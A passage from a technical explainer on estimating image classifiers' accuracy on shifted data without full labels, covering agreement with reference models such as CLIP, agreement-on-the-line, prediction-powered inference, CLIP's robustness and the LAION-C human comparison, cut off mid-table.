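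That is a wide range, even with a fairly good reference. With CLIP ViT-B/32, which is 63.2% accurate on ImageNet, the difference could be almost 37 points. The bound also requires the reference's error rate on the new photographs, which is unknown without labels. An ecologist who assumes the reference is 90% accurate because it scored 90% on another collection is assuming that the shift doesn't reduce its accuracy.

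### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

The invented example below compares two classifiers that each label 750 of 1,000 photographs correctly. The reference labels 900 correctly. One classifier has little in common with the reference, while the other is closely related to it, perhaps because it and the reference were trained on the same web images.

| Photographs out of 1,000 | Unrelated classifier | Related classifier |
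|---|---|---|
| Both right | 675 | 730 |
| Only the classifier right | 75 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 70 |
| Accuracy (%) | 75 | 75 |
| Agreement rate (%) | 68 | 80 |

Agreement with the reference makes the related classifier look 12 points better than the other. Agreement overestimates a classifier's accuracy whenever the classifier repeats the reference's mistake on more images than it labels correctly where the reference is wrong.

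A better classifier can even have a lower agreement rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose two classifiers get everything right that the reference gets right, and also correct some of its mistakes. Each correction counts as a disagreement. If the reference is 90% accurate, a classifier that corrects 2 mistakes in every 100 photographs has an accuracy of 92% and an agreement rate of 98%. One that corrects 6 has an accuracy of 96% and an agreement rate of 94%, so ranking the two by agreement puts the less accurate one first.

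Dorner and colleagues also ranked real language models using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of a set of multiple-choice questions, as the answer key. The ranking of the ten best models changed considerably. In another experiment, the answer key was right only 60% of the time, but its mistakes were random and the ranking stayed almost perfect. So a mediocre reference with unrelated mistakes can be more useful for ranking than a good one that shares mistakes with some of the candidates. If nothing is known about the shared mistakes, a 90%-accurate reference guarantees the order of two classifiers only if their rates of agreement with it differ by more than 20 percentage points.

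A tester can also compare the models' internal representations. *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) ranks the training images by how close a classifier places them to a new photograph, does the same with a foundation model, and scores how well the two rankings match. With CLIP as the foundation model, higher scores correlated with higher accuracy for an ImageNet classifier. The score could help a tester choose which predictions to distrust, but converting it into an accuracy estimate still requires labels.

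### Agreement-on-the-line

The ecologist has labelled photographs from her old cameras, and she can use them to measure how agreement and accuracy are related. She doesn't know whether the same relationship holds for photographs from the new cameras.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that for neural networks it often does. Accuracy on old and new images often follows a straight line, as it does for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Baek's team compared this line with the one for agreement between pairs of networks, on a scale stretched by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

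Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

When accuracy followed a line closely, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b. When accuracy didn't follow a line, neither did agreement. The second equation needs no labels, so a tester can use it to find a and b:

1. Run several networks on the labelled old images and the unlabelled new ones.
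2. Compute the agreement rate of every pair of networks on each set.
3. Fit a line to the pairs, and stop if they don't lie close to it.
4. Put each network's old accuracy into the line to estimate its new accuracy.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.76) = 0.706, and the line gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 66.0% on ImageNetV2. The line that Baek's team fitted to the true accuracies gives 64.0%, so the estimate is two percentage points too high.

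A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new images. Each pair of networks gives an equation for the average of their two unknown accuracies (on the stretched scale), and with at least three networks, a regression can estimate every network's accuracy.

The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. ATC, a rival method, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it on the old images equals the accuracy on those images. It then uses the share above that threshold on the new images as its accuracy estimate. "Plain agreement" uses the agreement rate between networks as the accuracy estimate.

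| New images | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a new CIFAR-10 test set) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another one) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Tumour tissue | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Camera traps | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Baek and colleagues report an estimation error of 2 percentage points or less where the linear relationship holds, but their own figures for CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2 are higher. The method is still far more accurate than plain agreement. Its advantage over ATC is smaller, except on weak networks, where ATC does badly.

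The last two rows are the known failures. On the tumour images, a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. On the camera-trap photographs, it explained 74% and 42%. ALine-D still did better than most of its rivals on these images, although the classifiers' average confidence gave a slightly closer estimate of accuracy on the camera traps (an average error of 4.46 points). An average error of five points is about as large as the drop in accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured on their first group of new cameras, so the ecologist would learn little from the estimate. She could see without labels that the agreement rates don't fit a line, which would at least warn her that the estimate may be poor.

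The method relies on an empirical pattern that seems to be specific to neural networks. Random forests and other older classifiers often had a straight agreement line too, but its slope and intercept didn't match those of the accuracy line. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri et al., 2023) derives conditions for the effect in random features regression, a simplified setting in which a model learns only how to weight a fixed set of random features. This doesn't yet amount to a theory of why the method works for a ResNet.

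A tester doesn't need many networks to estimate accuracy. Snapshots of one ResNet-50, saved during its training on ImageNet, were varied enough to estimate that network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 with an average error of 3.6 points.

### Models built on CLIP

Many current classifiers consist of a pretrained encoder and a small trained layer, called a head, that turns the encoder's vectors into classes. Two such classifiers with the same encoder may make nearly the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether the method still works for classifiers that share an encoder.

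The agreement line can predict accuracy on new images if each classifier's head starts training from different random weights. Changing only the order of the training images, or training each head on a different tenth of them, isn't enough. The classifiers then agree too often on the new images, so the agreement line underestimates the loss of accuracy. For CLIP encoders on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with different starting weights, 37.0% with different orders and 35.9% with different subsets.

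These errors are relative, so they aren't comparable with the percentage points in the table above. On ImageNetV2, the simpler version of the method had a relative error of 8.4%, or about five and a half percentage points for a classifier with a true accuracy of 65%. ATC did better, at 3.0%. On a collection of objects in four visual styles, the agreement method had errors of 10% to 14%, and ATC had errors of 28% to 84%. The comparison leaves out shifts on which the agreement rates didn't fit a line well, including the camera traps and the tumour images.

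The method was unreliable for comparing different pretrained models used zero-shot. This exception matters here because zero-shot CLIP is the usual reference model. Vision models pretrained on different datasets can also follow different accuracy lines, meaning that their effective robustness differs. A tester fitting a line to ordinary ImageNet classifiers should therefore leave CLIP out, even though it may be the most accurate model available on the new images.

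Some testers would prefer a guaranteed minimum accuracy to a best guess. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that earlier label-free estimates become less accurate as the classifier's true error rate rises, so they are least reliable under large shifts. Its method trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the old images and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the critic still disagrees with the classifier on few of the new images, the classifier's error probably hasn't risen by much. The guarantee is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the true labels don't differ from the classifier's answers more than the critic's answers do.

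### Ranking models by the cues that mislead them

All these methods need every candidate model's predictions on the new images, and many also use the model's confidence, which often stays high when a misleading cue causes a wrong answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) instead ranks vision–language models for a new collection without running them on it.

Their models answer yes/no questions about whether an object is present. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, many models will report a mouse that isn't there. To measure this tendency, Mohammad and Younis take 100 labelled photographs, erase an object while leaving the things that usually appear with it, and ask whether the object is there. They subtract the error rate on a control question about an unrelated absent object. The difference is the model's reliance on that cue, and its predicted error on the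 new collection is

predicted error = error on the old questions + reliance × share of new questions on which the cue misleads

With several cues, the last term becomes a sum. Suppose that model A has an error of 5% on the old questions and a reliance of 40 points, and model B has an error of 10% and a reliance of 10 points. If the cue misleads on 5% of the new questions, the predicted errors are 7% for A and 10.5% for B. If it misleads on half of the new questions, the predicted errors are 25% for A and 15% for B, so B becomes the better choice.

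The share of misleading questions comes from a separate detector, built on models such as CLIP. Detectors make mistakes, so Mohammad and Younis correct the share that it flags:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Measuring the two rates took between 650 and 1,200 labelled items from the new collection. The ranking therefore still requires some labels, but the same labelled sample can be used for any number of models.

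Choosing a model by this score gave an error rate of 18.8% on two collections of new photographs where most questions were misleading, compared with 30.4% for choosing by error on the old questions. It didn't help on a third collection, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted that it would. In a separate test, they pasted sentences denying the presence of a visible object onto photographs. Choosing by the models' confidence then led to a model more than 40 points worse than the best one, while choosing by the score stayed within 3 points of the best.

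Nobody has shown that the method works for ordinary classifiers with hundreds of classes. It seems most promising for a shift with an obvious cue, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. It would miss a cue that the tester hadn't thought to measure.

### Correcting agreement with a few labels

If the ecologist is going to label several hundred photographs anyway, she can use them to correct the agreement rate directly. The method is called prediction-powered inference. She has people label a random sample of the new photographs and computes

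estimated accuracy = agreement on the unlabelled photographs + average of (correct − agree) on the labelled ones

where "correct" is 1 if the classifier matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and "agree" is 1 if it matches the reference. The second term estimates how far agreement is from accuracy, so on average the result equals the true accuracy however bad the reference is.

The related classifier from the earlier example agrees with the reference on 80% of images. In a typical sample of 500 labelled photographs, it would correctly label 10 that the reference gets wrong and repeat the reference's mistake on 35. The correction is (10 − 35) / 500 = −5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to the true accuracy of 75%.

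She could also ignore the reference and simply count correct answers in the sample. The gain from using it is a smaller standard error. For 500 labels and an accuracy of 75%, plain counting has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 1.9 points

In the corrected estimate, agreement on tens of thousands of unlabelled photographs contributes almost no sampling error, so nearly all of it comes from the correction. The difference between "correct" and "agree" is 1 or −1 on some of the photographs that the reference gets wrong and 0 on all others. With a 90%-accurate reference, its variance is therefore at most 0.10, and the standard error is at most

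√(0.10 / 500) = 1.4 points

Without the reference, she would need about 940 labels instead of 500 to get an equally good estimate by plain counting. The labels describe the photographs, so she can also reuse them for every other classifier she wants to test.

A bad reference can make matters worse. If it is wrong on 37% of the photographs, the variance of the difference could be as high as 0.37, about twice that of plain counting. The remedy is a weighted average of the two estimates:

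final estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × plain count

The best λ is close to 0 when agreement carries little information about correctness. With many unlabelled photographs and the best λ, the standard error is that of a plain count with

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between "correct" and "agree". A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33 labels, and one of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3. Unless the correlation is perfect, the gain stays finite even with millions of unlabelled photographs.

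### Why the saving stops at half

Dorner and colleagues prove that the best correction can't save more than half the labels when the reference is no better at its job than the classifier is at its own. The theorem has several conditions:

- The labelled images are a random sample, and the score for each is simply right or wrong.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
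- The reference marks the classifier's answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the classifier answers correctly.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat the weighted average above. The gain is therefore at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), and the remaining step is to show that ρ² is at most one half.

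For the second part, let b be the classifier's accuracy, and let r be the probability that the classifier is right on an image, given whether the reference agrees with it. If we use r to predict whether the classifier is right, the average squared error is (1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b), because the variance of being right is b(1 − b) and knowing whether the reference agrees removes a fraction ρ² of it. This error also equals the average of r(1 − r).

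Now suppose we guess "right" with probability r and "wrong" otherwise. The guess fails with probability 2r(1 − r). Dorner and colleagues show that if the reference marks answers wrongly at least as often as the classifier gives wrong answers, this guess also fails on average at least that often, which is 1 − b. So

2 × (1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b) ≥ 1 − b

and dividing by 2b(1 − b) gives

1 − ρ² ≥ 1 / (2b) ≥ 1/2

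The gain is thus at most 2b, which cannot exceed 2. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the gain is at most 1.6, so 500 labels could replace at most 800.

If the reference marks answers incorrectly only ε times as often as the classifier makes mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε. For example, a reference that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the classifier could in principle make each label as useful as eight labels.

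The third condition concerns how accurately the reference marks the classifier's answers, which can differ from the reference's own accuracy when there are many classes. If the two give different wrong answers, the reference still correctly marks the classifier as wrong. Suppose that both are right on 80% of photographs and both are wrong on 15%. The reference marks 95% of the photographs correctly if their wrong answers always differ, which makes each label worth four, but only 80% if their wrong answers are always the same, which makes each label worth 1.07. On a task with 1,000 classes, a reference of the same accuracy can therefore be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how often its wrong answers match the classifier's.

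A reference can be highly accurate at marking a classifier's answers right or wrong and still save no labels. For example, if the classifier is right about 95% of images, a reference that agreed with every answer would mark 95% of them correctly.

### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several language models judging one another. On multiple-choice questions, each label was worth less than two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In a comparison of chatbots with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was sometimes close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict helped a little. They report that the gain was rarely above 50% in earlier applications of the correction.

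Their study includes no equivalent measurements for image classifiers. Results might be better on image tasks with many classes, for the reason given above, but how much better would depend on the classifier and the photographs.

One way past the limit is to accept a biased estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the evaluated model's failure rate together with two rates for the judge: how often it catches a failure and how often it reports a false one. They restrict the judge's rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample, which adds some bias but reduces the variance, especially when there are few labels. On language-model evaluations, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately had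 an error up to about 30% lower than the best competing method. The squared error of an unbiased estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. Even then, the ecologist would still have to label hundreds of photographs.

For a strong classifier on familiar images, a foundation model is a weak substitute for labels. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers are all more accurate on ordinary photographs than the CLIP model in their reference vote. To measure an accuracy of about 75% with a standard error of one percentage point, a tester needs 1,875 labels without a reference, and still needs about 940 if the reference makes each label as informative as two.

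The reference is more useful when the shift lowers the classifier's accuracy much more than the foundation model's. Suppose that a classifier's accuracy has fallen to 45% on photographs from a new camera, while the reference is still at 85%. Out of every 100 photographs, the reference gets 15 wrong, and the classifier gets 3 of these right and makes the same mistake as the reference on 4. Each label is then worth 3.8 labels used without the reference, so 500 labels give about the same precision as 1,900 would without it. The ecologist can also use the same 500 labels to check the 85% figure, because they estimate the reference's accuracy on the new photographs with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

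## How robust the foundation models are, compared with people

CLIP seemed well suited as a reference model when OpenAI released it in 2021, because it lost much less accuracy under distribution shifts than ordinary classifiers did. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6.

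A model can have high effective robustness and still have low accuracy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists results for CLIP ViT-B/32, the small model in Zhang and colleagues' reference vote. The model scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2, where the line that Recht's team fitted gives 50.2% for an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet score. But it scores only 44.1% on the household objects in ObjectNet and 42.3% on sketches. Whether its robustness extends to other kinds of image depends on the source of that robustness.

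### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions CLIP learned from, the text prompts it uses at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

To separate the effect of captions from the effect of images, one experiment used photographs that had both captions and class labels. The captions were the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. One network was trained on the captions with CLIP's method, and a similar network was trained on the class labels. Both showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on standard test images and accuracy on shifted ones, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting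 from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

These networks were weak. The best one trained on the Flickr captions alone scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from captions.

A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this collection have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the photographs without their text and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full collection. Both models kept about 53% of their standard accuracy, although the fine-tuned classifier had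 used language only to look up class names.

The other causes also explained little. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same images changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Some prompts did increase it, but only by making the classifier less accurate, which has the same effect as mixing in random answers. For example, suppose a classifier scores 60% on ImageNet and 46.4% on ImageNetV2, exactly on Recht's line. Replacing half of its answers with random ones lowers these scores to about 30% and 23%. The line, extended that far down, gives 13% on ImageNetV2, so the classifier's effective robustness has risen by ten points.

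Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images without labelling each one.

*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reports that models trained on images with captions outperformed models trained on images alone after researchers adapted both to new tasks. This advantage required a large dataset and captions that described the images consistently. The result is compatible with the finding that captions matter little for effective robustness, since better accuracy on a new task is not the same as effective robustness, and Flickr captions are often poor descriptions.

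Measured robustness also depends on the choice of baseline. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites an experiment that measured robustness relative to accuracy on YFCC-15M instead of ImageNet. By that measure, CLIP models were not significantly more robust than the others. Their advantage on ImageNet's shifts may therefore arise partly because ordinary classifiers were trained on ImageNet and CLIP was not.

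### Sketches in the training data

If varied training images make CLIP robust, the reason may simply be that they include pictures like those in the tests. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but other researchers have trained CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

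They also measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of each test image and its closest training image. A CLIP model got about 35% of sketches right when the training data contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

This correlation could have other causes, because common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The team therefore removed the similar images and retrained the model:

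1. Reduce LAION-400M to about 200 million images by removing duplicates and very similar images, and add ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
4. Train a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on the remaining images.

The model's training images are then no closer to any test sketch than those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The team repeated the procedure for other test sets, and for six of them combined.

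| Training data | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 43.99 |
| Without images close to the sketches | 8.3 | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same standard accuracy would get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's original advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the similar images reduced it by only about five points.

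But the procedure removed only individual images, so other sketches could remain. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, for example, similar dog sketches were removed but sketches of cats could stay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not measure performance on a truly unfamiliar kind of image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used classifiers to sort training images into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, and found many renditions still in the pruned data. It concludes that CLIP's published scores on such tests are very likely inflated.

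Together, these results suggest that CLIP learns to handle a style from many examples and can then recognize objects it has not seen in that style. This is useful in a reference model, but it also means that CLIP's good results on sketches are weak evidence of how well it handles images unlike anything on the web. An adversarial search may produce some images of that kind.

### Backgrounds, names and written words

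Training on varied images doesn't prevent a model from relying on misleading cues. The CounterAnimal dataset tests whether CLIP models rely on such cues. According to *SwordBench*, it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. One part shows the animals in their usual surroundings, and the other shows them in unusual ones, such as grass for a polar bear.

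Every CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did more than five points worse on animals against unusual backgrounds. The background may not be the whole reason, because for two of the models the gap stayed at around 10 and 6 points even with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings before classifying it.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by masking regions of an image and measuring how the model's answer changes. It attributes the errors mainly to changes in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar classes. For example, a polar bear on grass may also be further away or facing in an unusual direction, just as Vendrow's plates in the grass were empty.

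Waterbirds gives clearer evidence because it combines the same birds with both backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP's worst result is better than the 57.3% that Kumar reports for ordinary training, but an 18-point loss from the background alone is large for a model meant to serve as a reference for testing others.

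An ordinary classifier can depend less on a misleading cue than a foundation model does. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds noise only to the part of a photograph that contains such a cue. For the loggerhead, a sea turtle, noise on a background cue reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 84.6% to 30.8%. An ordinary ViT-B/32 fell from 76.9% to 46.2%, while a ResNet-50 fell from 96.9% to 23.1%. These results cover one class, and the percentages are consistent with only 65 photographs, so they show that CLIP can rely heavily on a background but not how often it does.

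Because CLIP compares images with text, it also has weaknesses that ordinary classifiers mostly lack. *From What to How* (2025) identifies more than 220 failures of CLIP models on ImageNet classes. The causes were misleading visual cues, words with two meanings, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing inside the image. CLIP models resisted misleading cues better than linear classifiers did, but were much worse with ambiguous names and written text. Larger models and more detailed prompts helped. In a label check, a word on a sign could therefore lead CLIP to reject a good picture.

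One advantage of a reference model with unusual weaknesses is that the classifier under test is less likely to share them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measures how much accuracy on each ImageNet class depends on misleading cues. The average correlation in this dependence between pairs of different models was 0.69, so most models struggle with the same classes. Zero-shot CLIP models had the lowest correlations with the other models.

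### Six distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C's corrupted images are unfamiliar to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but not to models trained on images from the web, which is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C*, a benchmark paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, easily found LAION images resembling those in ImageNet-C by searching for the corruptions' names.

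They designed six distortions that should be rare even in such a collection:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short, slanted strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
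- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", and chose 273 validation photographs for each broad class. Applying every distortion at every level gives about 131,000 images. Random guessing among the 16 classes would be right 6.25% of the time.

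To check that its distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the LAION-C paper uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distributions of features in two image collections. The distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Some of each distance probably comes from subject matter, since both benchmarks consist of ImageNet photographs, but the large difference suggests that LAION-C's distortions are further from ordinary web images.

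The researchers also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C. This is weaker evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, because a distortion can also make an image harder to classify by destroying information. To find out how much information remains, they fine-tuned ViT-H, a large CLIP-based model, on more than 336,000 training photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
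|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Most of the images therefore contain enough information to identify the class. (These averages don't fully match the paper's results for each level, which average about 45% for stickers before fine-tuning and 61% after, and about 12% for geometric shapes before fine-tuning.) The researchers warn that the fine-tuned model probably uses cues that people would not, so people can't necessarily recognise every solvable image.

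The LAION-C study tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. LAION-C separated strong models more clearly than older tests did. Across nine models trained on LAION data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other shifted test sets. The ranking also changed to some extent. For 40 models that do well on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66, so the tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

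### People and models on the same distortions

Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened laboratory. Each saw 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Participants first practised with other distortions, and they earned a bonus for each block of images they did well on.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. "Best model" is the highest score for that distortion among the models with published detailed results.

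| Distortion | Best person (%) | Average person (%) | Best model (%) | CLIP-based ViT-B/32 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 50.8 | 53.6 | 36.8 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 35.8 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 35.2 | 18.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 37.6 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 19.2 | 7.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 53.1 | 98.6 | 54.0 | 23.4 |

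On the last three distortions, the best model beats the best person by 18 to 41 points. On the others, their scores are close. Each person apparently saw only two distortions, with about 300 images of each, so the standard error is two to three points and these smaller differences could be due to chance. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people outperformed every model.

The comparison slightly favours the models, because it takes the best of dozens of models but the best of only about six people per distortion. People might also do better with more time. Neither point could plausibly explain the models' 35-point lead on the luminance checkerboard. A few years earlier, people were far ahead of the best networks on distorted images.

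However, this result applies to the largest models. EVA-G, the best overall, averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. The CLIP-based ViT-B/32 in the table averaged only 36.4%. It has the same basic design as the model in Zhang and colleagues' reference vote, but it was trained on LAION and then fine-tuned. Their surrogate oracle may therefore be less reliable on strange images than the human annotators it replaces.

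Models can also achieve high accuracy by relying on the background instead of the object. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, but some models still name the class, probably from visible bits of background. LAION-C counts such answers as correct, but a model that relies on the background would be more likely to fail on a polar bear on grass.

### Measuring whether errors coincide

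Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on completely different images. Error consistency measures how far their errors coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It counts how often both are right or both are wrong, and compares this with the rate expected if their errors were independent:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors coincide no more often than expected by chance. Unlike the agreement rate, the measure does not depend on whether two wrong answers are the same.

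Suppose that a person and a reference model are each right on 80% of images. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so the expected value is 0.68. If the observed value is 0.75, then

κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22

Of 1,000 images, the person and the reference are both right on 675, only the person is right on 125, only the reference is right on 125, and both are wrong on 75.

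Suppose one classifier gives exactly the person's answers and another gives exactly the reference's. Both are 80% accurate. The first agrees with the reference on at most 750 of the 1,000 images and the second agrees on all of them, so the classifier that matches the person scores at least 25 percentage points lower on agreement with the reference.

LAION-C reports an error consistency between people and models of 0 to 0.4 in its text and 0.15 to 0.45 in its chart caption, both far below 1. LAION-C concludes that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

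The low consistency may be partly due to the difference in accuracy. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person classifies 53.1% of images correctly and the best model 98.6%. Even if people failed on every image that the model missed, κ would be only about 0.03, because people fail on many images that the model gets right. A low κ is more informative when two observers have similar accuracy, as people and the best models do on vertical lines.

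The experiment also collected only one human response per image, so we can't tell from the data whether two people would fail on the same images. If the consistency between people were only 0.5, a model whose consistency with people was 0.4 would be almost as close to a person as another person is.

### Which standard a test should use

If a reference model is more accurate than people but makes different mistakes, its label check may keep images that only the model recognises. A classifier then loses points for misclassifying images that people can't recognise either.

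Whether that is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. If robustness means coping with changes that would not confuse a person, an image that people can't recognise doesn't belong in the test. A human standard also makes a classifier's failures easier to anticipate, because its users can look at an image and judge whether it should be easy to classify.

On the other hand, human ability is an odd upper limit to set for a model. A camera trap photograph can show a deer even if it is too dark for most people to tell. On the luminance checkerboard, the best person was wrong on more than a third of the images, so treating people's answers as the correct labels would penalise a model that got nearly everything right. LAION-C describes the high accuracy of the best models as reassuring, and suggests that these models use many different cues, so that distorting one no longer makes them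 fail. The loggerhead and Waterbirds results show that some CLIP models still depend heavily on a single cue, although those models are older and smaller than the best ones in LAION-C.

The choice is easier when we consider how each image got its label. LAION-C's distortions hide the object without turning it into something else, so the original label stays correct even if nobody can see the object. A real photograph also has a correct label, which an expert or a better view might establish. Accuracy is therefore the natural standard for both, and it is an advantage if the reference is more accurate than people.

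An image from Zhang and colleagues' search is different, because the program can repaint the object itself. If a picture that began as a dog now looks like an otter to people, a better model can't show that it is still a dog, because only what people see can settle its label. The reference therefore needs to resemble people as well as be accurate, so low error consistency is most worrying for this use.

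### Multimodal models and overlooked objects

Models that answer questions about images could replace CLIP as the reference. On a sample of LAION-C, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person's 47.0% but below the best vision models.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten such models could recognise objects that fit the picture poorly. It used CLIP and another image–text model, BLIP-2, to select these objects from labelled everyday photographs and driving scenes. An object qualified if either model gave it a low score or ranked another object above it. Objects that qualified under only one model went into the simpler set, and those that qualified under both went into the hard set. *OODBench* then asked the multimodal models whether the picture contained the object. Each question also appeared in a negative form, so a model that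 always answered "yes" would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary objects (%) | Simpler set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
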